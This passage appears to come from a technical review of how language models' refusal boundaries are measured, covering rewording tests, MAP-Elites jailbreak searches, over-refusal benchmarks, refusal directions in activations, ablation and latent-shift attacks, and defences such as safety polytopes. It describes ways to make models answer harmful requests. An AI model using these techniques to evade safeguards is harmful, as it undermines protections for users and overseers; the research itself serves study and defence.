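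The median entropy per prompt was zero for both models, because most prompts never flipped. Heverin also pooled all the answers for each model, which gave 0.293 bits for GPT-4o and 0.346 for GPT-4.1. These pooled figures depend only on the overall percentages in the table, so they don't show which prompts are unstable or whether the flips were spread evenly.

An entropy of zero is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. If a variation flips the refusal with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no flips in 25 independent tries is (1 − *p*)²⁵. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 11%, so a prompt with no observed flips could still have a true flip rate up to that level, at 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 tries without a flip, and the limit applies only to variations of the kind tested.

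### Why the boundary is a band

Heverin's totals imply one answer per variation, so a flip could come from the new wording or from random token sampling. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured the effect of sampling by keeping each prompt's wording fixed. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

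Depending on the model, between 18.4% and 27.7% of the prompts got more than one label, which is not far below the share of Heverin's prompts that flipped at least once under rewording. The two studies used different models and prompts, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other. But to attribute flips to wording, an evaluator needs a control that runs the unchanged prompt just as many times.

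Temperature explains part of the pattern. It divides every logit before the model turns them into probabilities. If a refusing and a complying first token are the only realistic options, and the first token settles the outcome, the refusal probability is

*r* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*g*/*T*))

where *g* is the logit gap and *T* the temperature. A gap of 2 gives a refusal probability of 88% at a temperature of 1 and 98% at 0.5. More generally, *r* lies between 5% and 95% whenever *g* is between −2.9*T* and 2.9*T*. The boundary is then a band of prompts that can go either way, and its width is proportional to the temperature.

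Larsen's results broadly fit this. With five seeds at a temperature of 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts changed label. At a temperature of 0, where the band should shrink to a line, 4.9% to 12.0% still did. Larsen attributes some of these changes to tiny rounding differences in the processors' arithmetic. Qwen 2.5 produced identical text under all five seeds for only 154 prompts (17.6%). The judge also caused some of the changes, labeling identical answers inconsistently for 9 of those 154 prompts.

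The share of prompts that flip also depends on how a flip is defined. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label when full compliance, partial compliance and refusal were separate labels. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, this fell to 11.4%, so more than half of the unstable prompts had moved only between partial compliance and refusal.

Instability again depended on the type of request. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By this measure, 89.3% of 112 requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of 15 prompts about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm at all.

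Finding the exact point in the band where *r* equals one half is expensive. To show that a refusal probability *r* differs from one half, an evaluator needs roughly

*n* ≈ *r*(1 − *r*) × (1.96 / (*r* − 0.5))²

answers. That is 92 answers for a prompt with *r* = 0.6 and about 9,600 for one with *r* = 0.51. A more practical result is a range, such as the set of rewordings whose measured refusal rate is between 20% and 80%.

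A few answers are enough to label a prompt that is far from the middle of the band. For Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority label of five answers for 90.3% of prompts, and the majority of three matched it for 94.8%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples came from the same five answers.

### A grid of phrasings

A fixed set of rewordings covers only the styles its author thought of. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, covered a wider range with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution it finds in each cell of a grid instead of one overall winner. One axis of their 25-by-25 grid runs from direct requests to metaphorical or hypothetical ones, and the other runs from no claim of authority to a strong claim of expert or administrator status. GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, scored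 each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes to determine its cell.

The search began with 100 prompts and ran for 15,000 rounds:

1. **Select and alter.** Pick a stored prompt at random and change it.
2. **Score the answer.** Send the new prompt to the model under test. Two judge models score the answer from 0 to 1 in each of ten categories of harm, and the highest category score counts.
3. **Store.** Put the prompt in its cell if the cell is empty or holds a prompt with a lower score.

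The three main maps look very different:

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 63.0% | 36.3% | 72.3% |
| Filled cells scoring above 0.5 | 370 of 394 | 146 of 227 | none |
| Mean score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The map shows the worst answer found in each cell, so it does not mean that Llama-3-8B complies with 94% of harmful requests. Fifteen thousand rounds over 625 cells is an average of 24 tries per cell. If one try in ten produced a harmful answer, a cell with 24 independent tries would contain at least one about 92% of the time. The models also answered at a temperature of 0.7, so a cell can keep a high score that the same prompt would rarely get again.

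GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of exactly 0.50 may partly reflect the scoring formula. The score gives equal weight to the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their numerical ratings, so it cannot exceed 0.50 if no judge votes "unsafe". The absence of unsafe votes would still be a good result for the model, but the plateau on its map would reveal little about the shape of its boundary. GPT-5-Mini was also used to place the prompts on the grid and help rewrite them, in addition to being one of the models tested.

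Munshi and colleagues call the result a manifold, which they define as the set of points given by each prompt's two axis scores or by its sentence vector from a separate network. But a finite collection of prompts produces isolated points, not a continuous surface. The square grid is flat and continuous because the researchers chose two continuous scales, and it would be so however the models behaved.

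A weaker claim, that prompts close together on the grid get similar scores, may still hold, but the evidence is mixed. Llama-3-8B's map is nearly uniform, but GPT-OSS-20B's map has high and low scores side by side, and the researchers describe it as rough and fragmented. Maps also vary between runs. In three shorter runs on another model, Llama 4 Maverick, the share of cells filled averaged 24.3%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

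The larger problem is that both axes describe the phrasing and neither describes the request. Neighbouring cells can hold prompts about different subjects, such as fraud and privacy, so their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to indirectness or authority. Heverin found that the request mattered more than the phrasing, so this grid may omit the most important variable. Repeating the search separately for each category of harm would help. As they stand, the maps are better evidence of how widely failures occur across styles of phrasing than of where a boundary lies. A later section on mathematical bounds covers the paper's argument that continuous input filters cannot remove such regions.

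### Matched harmful and benign pairs

Varying a refused prompt tests only one side of the boundary, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect result. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic test both sides. If the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one, its refusal boundary lies between them, as the policy boundary does.

López-Ávila and colleagues generated such pairs for political persuasion by rewriting each harmful prompt as both a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same subject. They varied how clear-cut the harm was and discarded pairs that drifted off topic. For testing, they applied the same procedure to an earlier collection of prompts, which produced 1,539 pairs.

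Their training method, boundary-aware self-distillation, teaches the model mostly from its own answers:

- **Harmful prompts.** The researchers add an instruction that tells the model to refuse, check that it did, and remove the instruction. They then train the model to produce the same refusal without being told to.
- **Harmless prompts.** The model answers normally. Training then penalises it for moving its token probabilities away from those of a frozen copy of the original model.

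The harmful prompts a model is most inclined to answer can go missing from this process unnoticed. With one attempt per prompt, the model failed to produce a usable refusal for 19.9% of the harmful prompts, which would have left them without training examples. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced the failure rate to 0.2%.

Adding about 5,000 harmless halves of pairs to the training data raised the share of harmless test prompts the model answered from 67.1% to 95.8%, and lowered the share of harmful ones it refused from 91.9% to 87.7%. These rates imply that the model got both halves right for between 59% and 67% of test pairs before the addition, and for between 84% and 88% afterwards. Even in the least favourable case, the refusal boundary ran between the two halves of many more pairs than before.

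The source of the harmless answers also mattered. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from another dataset with the model's own checked answers. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe answers rose modestly elsewhere. They tested one topic and mainly one model, Qwen3-8B, so the size of these effects may differ for other topics and models.

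### Choosing harmless prompts near the boundary

Most harmless prompts are far from the boundary and get an answer from any model, so a random sample of them reveals little about over-refusal. Pan and colleagues developed a method called RASS to pick out the informative ones. It needs the model's activations as well as its answers:

1. **Generate.** A language model writes toxic prompts in seven languages and rewrites each one as several harmless prompts that still sound alarming. A filter removes any that remain toxic.
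2. **Find a direction.** The researchers collect harmless prompts that several models refuse. They subtract the average activation of harmful prompts from the average activation of these over-refused ones, after compressing the activations to fewer dimensions.
3. **Rank.** For each candidate, they take the change in activation from a harmful prompt to the candidate and compute the cosine of its angle with that direction. The highest-scoring candidates go into the test set.

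The selection worked very well for some models. Llama-2-7B refused 6.0% of the English prompts in the unselected pool and 61.3% of those in the resulting benchmark, MORBench. The selection made little difference for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which refused 1.6% of the pool and 2.1% of the benchmark.

The cosine measures only the direction of the change from a harmful prompt, not how far the activation has moved, so a high score does not show that a prompt is near the boundary. Pan and colleagues' plots place the selected prompts between the harmful and benign clusters, but the strongest evidence that these prompts are near the boundary is that some models refuse them much more often.

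Training on the selected prompts helped only slightly. Pan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. The refusal rate on MORBench fell from 32.6% to 31.8% for a Llama 2 model and from 25.4% to 23.9% for Qwen2.5. Training on randomly chosen prompts lowered the rates to 32.3% and 24.7%, so selecting the prompts gained less than one percentage point in both cases. López-Ávila and colleagues reduced wrongful refusals by about 29 points, but the two studies' prompts and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

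### Minimal edits as explanations

A small edit that changes a decision can also explain it. If a model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" but answers when "stop" replaces "kill", the refusal probably depended on the word "kill". Researchers call the edited input a counterfactual explanation. Finding the smallest such edit is the same problem as finding the nearest boundary point, except that the edit may change the meaning of the input.

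Asking the model to suggest the edit would take much less computation than searching for it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether this works on problems small enough to search completely. In one, a model had to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were 1,920 possible inputs (80 ages and 24 levels of education). The researchers collected the model's prediction for every input, so they knew the smallest edit that would change each prediction. They then asked the model for an edit that would change its prediction and tested it in a new conversation.

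When the request did not mention the size of the edit, the edits usually worked but were far larger than necessary. Edits by OpenAI's o3 model changed its prediction every time on all three of the study's tasks. But on the house-price task, they exceeded the smallest edit that would have changed the prediction by an average of 42% of the greatest distance possible in the dataset. The model often proposed the largest house allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

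When prompted for the smallest possible edit, the seven models mostly made edits too small to cause a flip. On the income task, their average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, they found the smallest edit that caused a flip only 14.9% of the time.

An unstable boundary does not explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways and ran Llama 3.3 70B on them at a temperature of 1.0. The model's predictions varied only in a narrow region around the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under all 50 wordings. Difficulty with the distance measure does not fully explain the failures either, because o3 always picked the closest of four options in a separate test. The researchers also read 30 samples of another model's written reasoning and found no attempt to predict its own response to the edited input. Telling that model to make such predictions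 raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Larger models do better on ordinary text, at least by a looser standard. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and short passages just enough to change how the models themselves classified them. With the basic prompt, a one-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded on 3% of the reviews and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on 94%. Across all settings, each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate.

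These results are compatible with the low rates that Mayne and colleagues found. The 72-billion-parameter model's edits to the reviews averaged an edit distance of about 22% of the text's length, and nobody knows how much smaller a successful edit could have been. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to list the words behind its decision and change only those. This usually made the edits smaller but did not consistently make them more successful.

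The test has to take place in a new conversation. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven models to revise arithmetic problems so that the answer became a given number. With a basic prompt, at most 13% of any model's revisions produced the target number in a new conversation. One Mistral model's success rate rose from 0% to 86% when the earlier exchange was still in view, possibly because the model could copy the target number from it. When the prompt instead told the model to identify the parts of the problem behind its answer and change only those, the same Mistral model succeeded more than 70% of the time in a new conversation, but only 1% of the time with the earlier exchange in view.

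None of these three studies covered refusals, and the results for refusals may differ. But a chat model that refuses a request and suggests a rewording it would accept is making the same kind of prediction about itself. Sending the rewording several times, each time in a new conversation, tests that prediction.

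## The refusal boundary inside a model's activations

Unlike prompts, which are discrete, activations are lists of real numbers that can change by any amount. Someone with access to a model's weights can read the activation at one layer, add a vector to it and let the remaining layers run. The geometry of straight boundaries then applies again, at least approximately. Much of the research on refusal is about how good this approximation is.

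### One direction and one threshold

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by taking the difference in means. They average the activations for requests that the model refuses and subtract the average for requests that it answers. Arditi and colleagues popularised the method for refusal in 2024. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) recount in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that removing this one direction from the activations reduced refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made models refuse harmless ones.

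Suppose each activation in a toy model consists of two numbers. The activations average (3, 2) for refused requests and (−1, 2) for answered ones. The difference is (4, 0), and dividing it by its length gives the unit direction *r* = (1, 0). The midpoint between the averages has a first coordinate of 1, which is a natural threshold *b*. A linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier on activations, predicts refusal for an activation *x* whenever *r*·*x* is greater than *b*.

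By the same straight-line formula as for image classifiers, the shortest way to the probe's boundary is to move against *r* by exactly the excess, *r*·*x* − *b*. The nearest boundary point is

*x* − (*r*·*x* − *b*)*r*

For *x* = (3, 4), this is (1, 4), a move of 2.

Directional ablation, the operation behind the 2024 result, instead removes the whole component along *r*, giving *x* − (*r*·*x*)*r*. It moves (3, 4) to (0, 4), a distance of 3. The two operations coincide only when *b* = 0, which means the boundary passes through the origin. With *b* = 1, ablation goes 1 unit past the boundary, and with *b* = −1, it stops 1 unit short and leaves the activation on the refusing side. In *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) interpret ablation as a projection onto a probe's boundary.

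The difference in means is also not always perpendicular to the best flat boundary. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 2), but both groups have four times as much variance in the second coordinate as in the first. The best linear classifier gives less weight to the noisier coordinate, so its boundary is perpendicular to (2, 0.5), which is 31 degrees away from the difference in means. Measuring along the difference in means would therefore overestimate the shortest distance to the boundary.

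Probes can predict refusal very well. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) scored prompts along a difference-in-means direction at each layer of a model and calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. The AUC first passed 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996 to 0.998 in layers 50 to 55. But the three forms of prompt in the study were already separable at layer 1, so separation alone can't explain refusal. Testing whether crossing a probe's boundary changes the model's answer requires changing the activation and running the rest of the model.

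### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, define a refusal direction by what happens when someone changes it. They require two properties:

- **Monotonic scaling.** Adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely.
- **Surgical ablation.** Removing the direction ends refusals of harmful requests but leaves answers to harmless ones as they were.

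They then search for a direction by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. The search minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The first is high if the model still refuses harmful requests after the direction is removed, and the second is high if it still answers harmless requests after the direction is added. The third, the retain loss, measures how much removal changes the model's token probabilities on harmless requests.

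The retain loss reduced side effects. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the scores of seven models by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for the optimised direction. Any such drop means that the direction carries information about something besides refusal, so a change along it affects more than refusal.

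Wollschläger and colleagues next searched for sets of perpendicular directions such that every mixture of them with no negative amounts also had the required properties. These mixtures form a cone. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Cones with more dimensions were less effective, and effectiveness fell faster in smaller Qwen models than in larger ones.

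A cone does not by itself rule out a single flat boundary. Five perpendicular directions can all make the same angle with the shortest path across such a boundary, with a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Adding any of the five then crosses the boundary after about 2.2 times the shortest distance. Mixtures of them cross it sooner, so the five directions at the cone's edges are the least efficient. This matches Wollschläger and colleagues' description of cones whose edges tend to lose their effect first.

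Results from removing directions are harder to explain with a flat boundary. If an activation's refusal component were spread evenly over five perpendicular directions, removing one would take away only a fifth of it. But Wollschläger and colleagues removed directions at every layer, so small effects could build up.

### Why perpendicular directions can interfere

Removing one of two perpendicular directions from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but can change it at later layers. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along *r* and 3 along a perpendicular direction *v*. Removing *v* leaves the component along *r* at 2. If the next layer's output along *r* equals the old *r* component plus half the *v* component, that output is 3.5 without the removal and 2 with it.

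Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction in real models to be perpendicular to the difference in means. Removing either direction still weakened the other in later layers, so they proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer.

They still found several refusal directions that approximately passed this test, though each new one had less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, but combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect. This is better evidence against a single hyperplane than the cones are, because it suggests that separate mechanisms contribute to refusal. But the researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target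 answers, so they may have missed mechanisms that differ more.

Perpendicular directions may also be the wrong thing to look for. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) used self-organising maps, which summarise a cloud of data with a grid of representative points, and found several distinct but related refusal directions that were not perpendicular.

### Eleven kinds of refusal and one control

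Models refuse for many reasons besides safety. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

Adding the directions nevertheless had very similar effects. The researchers used 200 test prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. In Gemma, adding any of the eleven directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses.

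A flat boundary could produce this result. If each direction were an equal mix of a shared part, perpendicular to the boundary, and an unrelated part of its own, the cosine between any two directions would be 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. Each direction would cross the boundary after about 1.4 times the shortest distance, whatever its unrelated part.

The main test is weak, though, because it pushed the models so hard that they refused nearly everything, and almost any directions that end in blanket refusal would look alike at that point. Weaker pushes gave a broadly similar trade-off, but some non-safety directions took effect more gradually. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left both refusal rates at about half, roughly where they started.

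The directions did produce different styles of refusal. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person led to refusals stressing that it is not human, while the direction from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. A measure that only counts refusals and answers would miss this difference.

"One control" is a fair description of adding refusal directions but not of removing them, because removal revealed more differences between directions. Removing a direction from Qwen ended from under 1% to 73.5% of the refusals in a common test set, depending on the category the direction came from. Models with a safety-based direction removed still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the unclear or impossible requests. However, a direction computed from all eleven categories together had a broad effect in all three models.

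Joad and colleagues looked for the cause with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. A small core of features was active across the eleven categories, and many others were specific to one topic or style. Directions rebuilt from refusal features alone had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. This suggests that refusal directions are different combinations of partly shared features, and that the flat boundary describes the part they have in common.

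### Recognising harm and refusing

Refused requests in these studies are usually harmful and answered ones harmless, so a difference in means can mix the model's recognition of harm with its tendency to refuse. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models encode the two separately. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) discusses this result. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and Sun that likewise splits refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal.

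If this is right, describing the activation space takes at least two axes, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or refuse one it represents as harmless. Two activations at the same distance from a refusal probe's boundary could therefore have very different positions on the harmfulness axis. To separate the axes, researchers need examples of all four combinations, including harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused. Most difference-in-means studies compare only refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal vary together.

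### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model's activations can move relative to the refusal boundary as it writes. Yang, Meier and colleagues studied this in an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They shifted its activations away from refusal along a difference-in-means direction and varied how they handled the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

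| Chain of thought | Activations shifted while answering? | Refusals that became answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from the normal run | Yes | 39% |
| Left out | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten during the shift | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten during an earlier shift | No | 48% |

These rates are from the most effective layer. Many refusals persisted when the original reasoning was kept, even though the activations had moved. When the model wrote its reasoning during a shift, about half of the effect remained after the shift ended. The refusal signal is therefore partly in the activations and partly in the text that the model takes as input as it continues. A hyperplane at one token position captures only the part in the activations. The experiments did not test which statements in the reasoning mattered, and results from one model may not carry over to others.

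The refusal signal in the activations also depends on token position. In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They measured how far each token's activation extended along refusal vectors taken from the chat model, averaged over the layers. The two kinds of model gave partly similar results on the tokens of harmful prompts. At the first generated token, which begins the chain of thought in a reasoning model, the signal stayed strong in the chat model but fell sharply in the reasoning model.

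The size of the drop varied between model pairs. Relative to the average signal strength, the gap between the two models widened by 189% in the eight-billion-parameter Llama pair but by only 20% in the seven-billion-parameter Qwen pair. This pattern also differs from the earlier finding that refusal scores in some reasoning models stay high until the last few tokens of reasoning. Evaluators who report an activation distance for a reasoning model should therefore state the token position where they measured it, and ideally measure at several positions.

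### Stable regions and sharp edges

Methods such as DeepFool assume that the slope of the model's output at the starting point can be used to estimate the distance to the boundary, but in language models the slope can be almost zero until just before the boundary.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, replaced a model's activation after the first layer with each of 50 points on a straight line between the activations of two prompts, and measured how far the final activation moved. When the prompts had different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", the output barely changed at first, then jumped and levelled off. When the prompts had similar meanings, the output changed at a fairly steady rate.

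The flat areas are called stable regions. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, with models of up to seven billion parameters, the jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper as training went on. Untrained models with random weights showed an almost steady change. Interpolating at the seventh layer instead of the first gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump.

This can make a straight-line estimate overshoot the boundary. Suppose the logit gap is tanh(6 × (0.5 − *t*)), where *t* is the fraction of the way from one activation to the other. This S-shaped curve crosses zero at *t* = 0.5. At *t* = 0, the gap is 0.995 and is falling at a rate of 0.059 per unit of *t*. A straight line with that slope reaches zero at *t* = 16.8, about 34 times as far away as the actual boundary, so DeepFool's first step would go far beyond the second activation at *t* = 1.

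Using the logit gap doesn't avoid the problem, because Janiak and colleagues found the same flat, steep, flat pattern in the gap between two prompts' most likely next tokens. Bisection is safer, and it works here because two activations, unlike two prompts, always have a midpoint. It finds where the line between them crosses an edge, but not whether there is a closer edge in another direction.

How far an activation can move before the model's later activations change much also depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations towards a chosen direction while keeping their length constant, and recorded the smallest angle at which later activations changed by more than a set amount. Directions for concepts such as gender or wealth generally had more effect than random ones.

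They also rotated towards mixtures of two concepts. If only the suitably scaled size of a change mattered, the angles for the mixtures would trace an ellipse. The measured curve bulged outwards between the concepts. They described the bulge with an exponent *p*, where 2 gives an ellipse and larger values give a squarer shape. They found *p* was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. When two concepts are equally sensitive, an exponent of 2.3 means a rotation towards an even mixture has to go about 5% further than one towards either concept alone.

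Neither study tested refusal. If refusals behave the same way, the nearest edge is more likely to lie along a direction the model uses for some concept than along an arbitrary mixture. The findings also come from models with at most nine billion parameters, and they vary. Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as an exception to their pattern, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

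### Testing and training with shifted activations

Adversarial training enlarges margins in image classifiers by training them on perturbed images. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, apply the same idea to activations. They first add a random vector at one layer and check whether the model still refuses. As a smoother measure, they also calculate the negative log-likelihood of the original refusal:

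−Σ log (probability of each token in the original response)

A rise in this number means the shift made the original refusal less likely, even if the model still refuses. The number covers the entire response, unlike the first-token logit gap.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random shifts at the most sensitive layer produced unsafe answers to 41% of 100 harmful requests. For 96% of the requests, a random shift succeeded at one or more layers. This second figure is a weaker measure of distance to the refusal boundary than it seems, because each of the model's 32 layers gives another chance to succeed. If every layer had an independent 10% chance, about 97% of requests would flip at least once. Choosing the direction with gradients instead of at random doubled the rate at the most sensitive layer to 82%.

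The shifts that Gu and colleagues describe as minor are as long as the activation itself, because their formula gives the added vector the same mean and standard deviation as the activation. A random vector of that length is usually close to perpendicular to the activation, so adding it makes the activation about 1.4 times as long and turns it by about 45 degrees. The test therefore measures how well refusal withstands large random disturbances and does not find the smallest change that flips it.

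Their defence, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds such shifts at the most fragile layers and trains the model for 20 steps to give its original response anyway. They then average the new weights with the old ones, in a proportion chosen to keep accuracy on common-sense questions within five percentage points of the original. The table shows the share of shifts that succeeded, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its nearest measured neighbours, along with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

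| Model | Successful shifts, before and after | GSM8K accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57%, 22% | 76%, 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 29%, 9% | 91%, 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35%, 28% | 82%, 79% |

The improvement is large in two of the three models and small in the third. Training and testing use the same kind of random shift, so the improvement could occur without the shortest change that flips a refusal becoming longer. Image classifiers trained to resist changes measured in one norm sometimes became no more robust to changes measured in another, and a similar gap could exist here between random and chosen directions.

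### A safe region with many faces

A defence can also use the projection formula to move an unsafe activation back to the safe side by the shortest route. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) do this with several boundaries at once. Their safety polytope is a region with flat faces, each of which limits some combination of features. An activation counts as safe only if it satisfies every limit.

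In the toy model, let the limits be *x*₁ ≤ 1 and *x*₂ ≤ 2. The activation (3, 4) exceeds both. Correcting for only the first limit would move it to (1, 4), which is still outside the safe region. The nearest safe point is (1, 2), which is 2 away in each coordinate, for a total change of 4. This total is the L1 norm of the change, which Chen, As and Krause minimise.

The faces are learned from examples labeled only "safe" or "unsafe". Before the limits are applied, a small network called a concept encoder converts the activation into features and sets any negative values to zero. The faces are flat in the space of these features, but the zeroing makes them bend in the space of the original activations. Some faces came to respond mainly to particular kinds of harm, even though the labels didn't include categories. A single refusal direction could not specialize in this way.

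While the model writes, the system checks each activation and corrects any that fall outside the region. Chen, As and Krause trained the polytope on examples from the three most effective attack methods for each model and tested it on nine methods. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

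For Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural classifier separated safe from unsafe examples more accurately than the polytope (97.3% against 91.2%). But it protected the models less well when the researchers used it to correct activations. Classification only requires the boundary to put points on the correct side, while correction also requires it to have the right position and orientation.

Adding faces to the polytope helped at first, but there was little gain after 20 to 30, and many faces were rarely used. The system takes only a few optimisation steps, so its corrections are approximate and the polytope gives no guarantee. The corrected Ministral model also wrote incoherent text under many attacks, so attack success may have fallen partly because its answers were useless rather than safe.

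### Can a prompt produce the same activation?

Users of a chat product can't add a vector to an activation, so a short distance to the refusal boundary in activation space matters to them only if some prompt has a similar effect.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering does. The set of possible prompts is countable, so prompts produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space. Shifting one of these points by a vector has probability zero of landing exactly on another. The proof covers random vectors and difference-in-means directions. If a vector is chosen specifically to make two prompts' activations match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

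They also looked for prompts that would produce the shifted activations in three models. One method, which recovers a prompt from its activations token by token, found no match. Putting worked examples in front of the prompt did not reproduce the shifted activations either.

This does not conflict with *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025), which proves that transformers, the type of network behind these language models, can almost always produce any output if the input embeddings can take any value. The paper's theorems do not directly apply to prompts, whose embeddings must come from a fixed vocabulary.

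Most of a ball in a 4,096-dimensional activation space is far from the activation of any short prompt. There are about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000, but it would take at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³, prompts to put every point in the ball within half a radius of a prompt's activation. We can't tell from this count whether a particular shifted activation is that far from every short prompt's activation, because real activations are not spread evenly.

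A prompt also doesn't need to match a shifted activation to have the same effect on refusal. In the toy model, the shift took (3, 4) to (1, 4), but any activation with a first coordinate below 1 is also on the answering side. A prompt that produced (0.5, 9) would also be answered, although that activation is far from (1, 4). Mishra and colleagues overstate their result when they say that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour. Their proof rules out identical internal states, but different states can lead to the same answer.

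Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether a prompt could weaken one of their independent refusal directions. They optimised extra text both to weaken the direction and to obtain an answer. The text greatly reduced how strongly the activations expressed that direction, and the model answered 36% of the harmful requests, about as many as when the researchers removed the direction themselves. Prompts can therefore change activations along at least some of the directions found inside a model. However, the optimised text was not ordinary wording, so the test does not show how far a natural rewording would move the activation. An evaluator can measure that by running a set of rewordings with the same meaning and recording the change in *r*·*x* for each one.

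## How far a model's weights can move before refusal fails

Changing a model's weights affects every answer it gives afterwards, whereas changing a prompt or an activation affects only one. Developers change the weights whenever they fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Either can accidentally move the model across the refusal boundary. A model's safety basin is the region of weight space around its current weights in which it still refuses harmful requests.

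### Three ways to size a weight change

One measure is the length of the change divided by the length of the existing weights, calculated separately for each layer. A relative length of 0.1 means that the change is a tenth as long as the layer's list of weights. The measure is relative because a change of a given length could be negligible in a layer with large weights but drastic in one with small weights.

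The size of a change can also be measured by its rank. A layer's weights form matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The rank of a change to a matrix is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to it, where each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which trains only low-rank changes. A rank-8 change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can alter all 16.8 million weights, but it takes only 65,536 numbers to describe, about 0.4% as many.

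The third measure is the number of neurons altered. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the activation, multiplies a fixed list of output weights by that number, and adds the result back to the activation. A sparse change alters only a few neurons.

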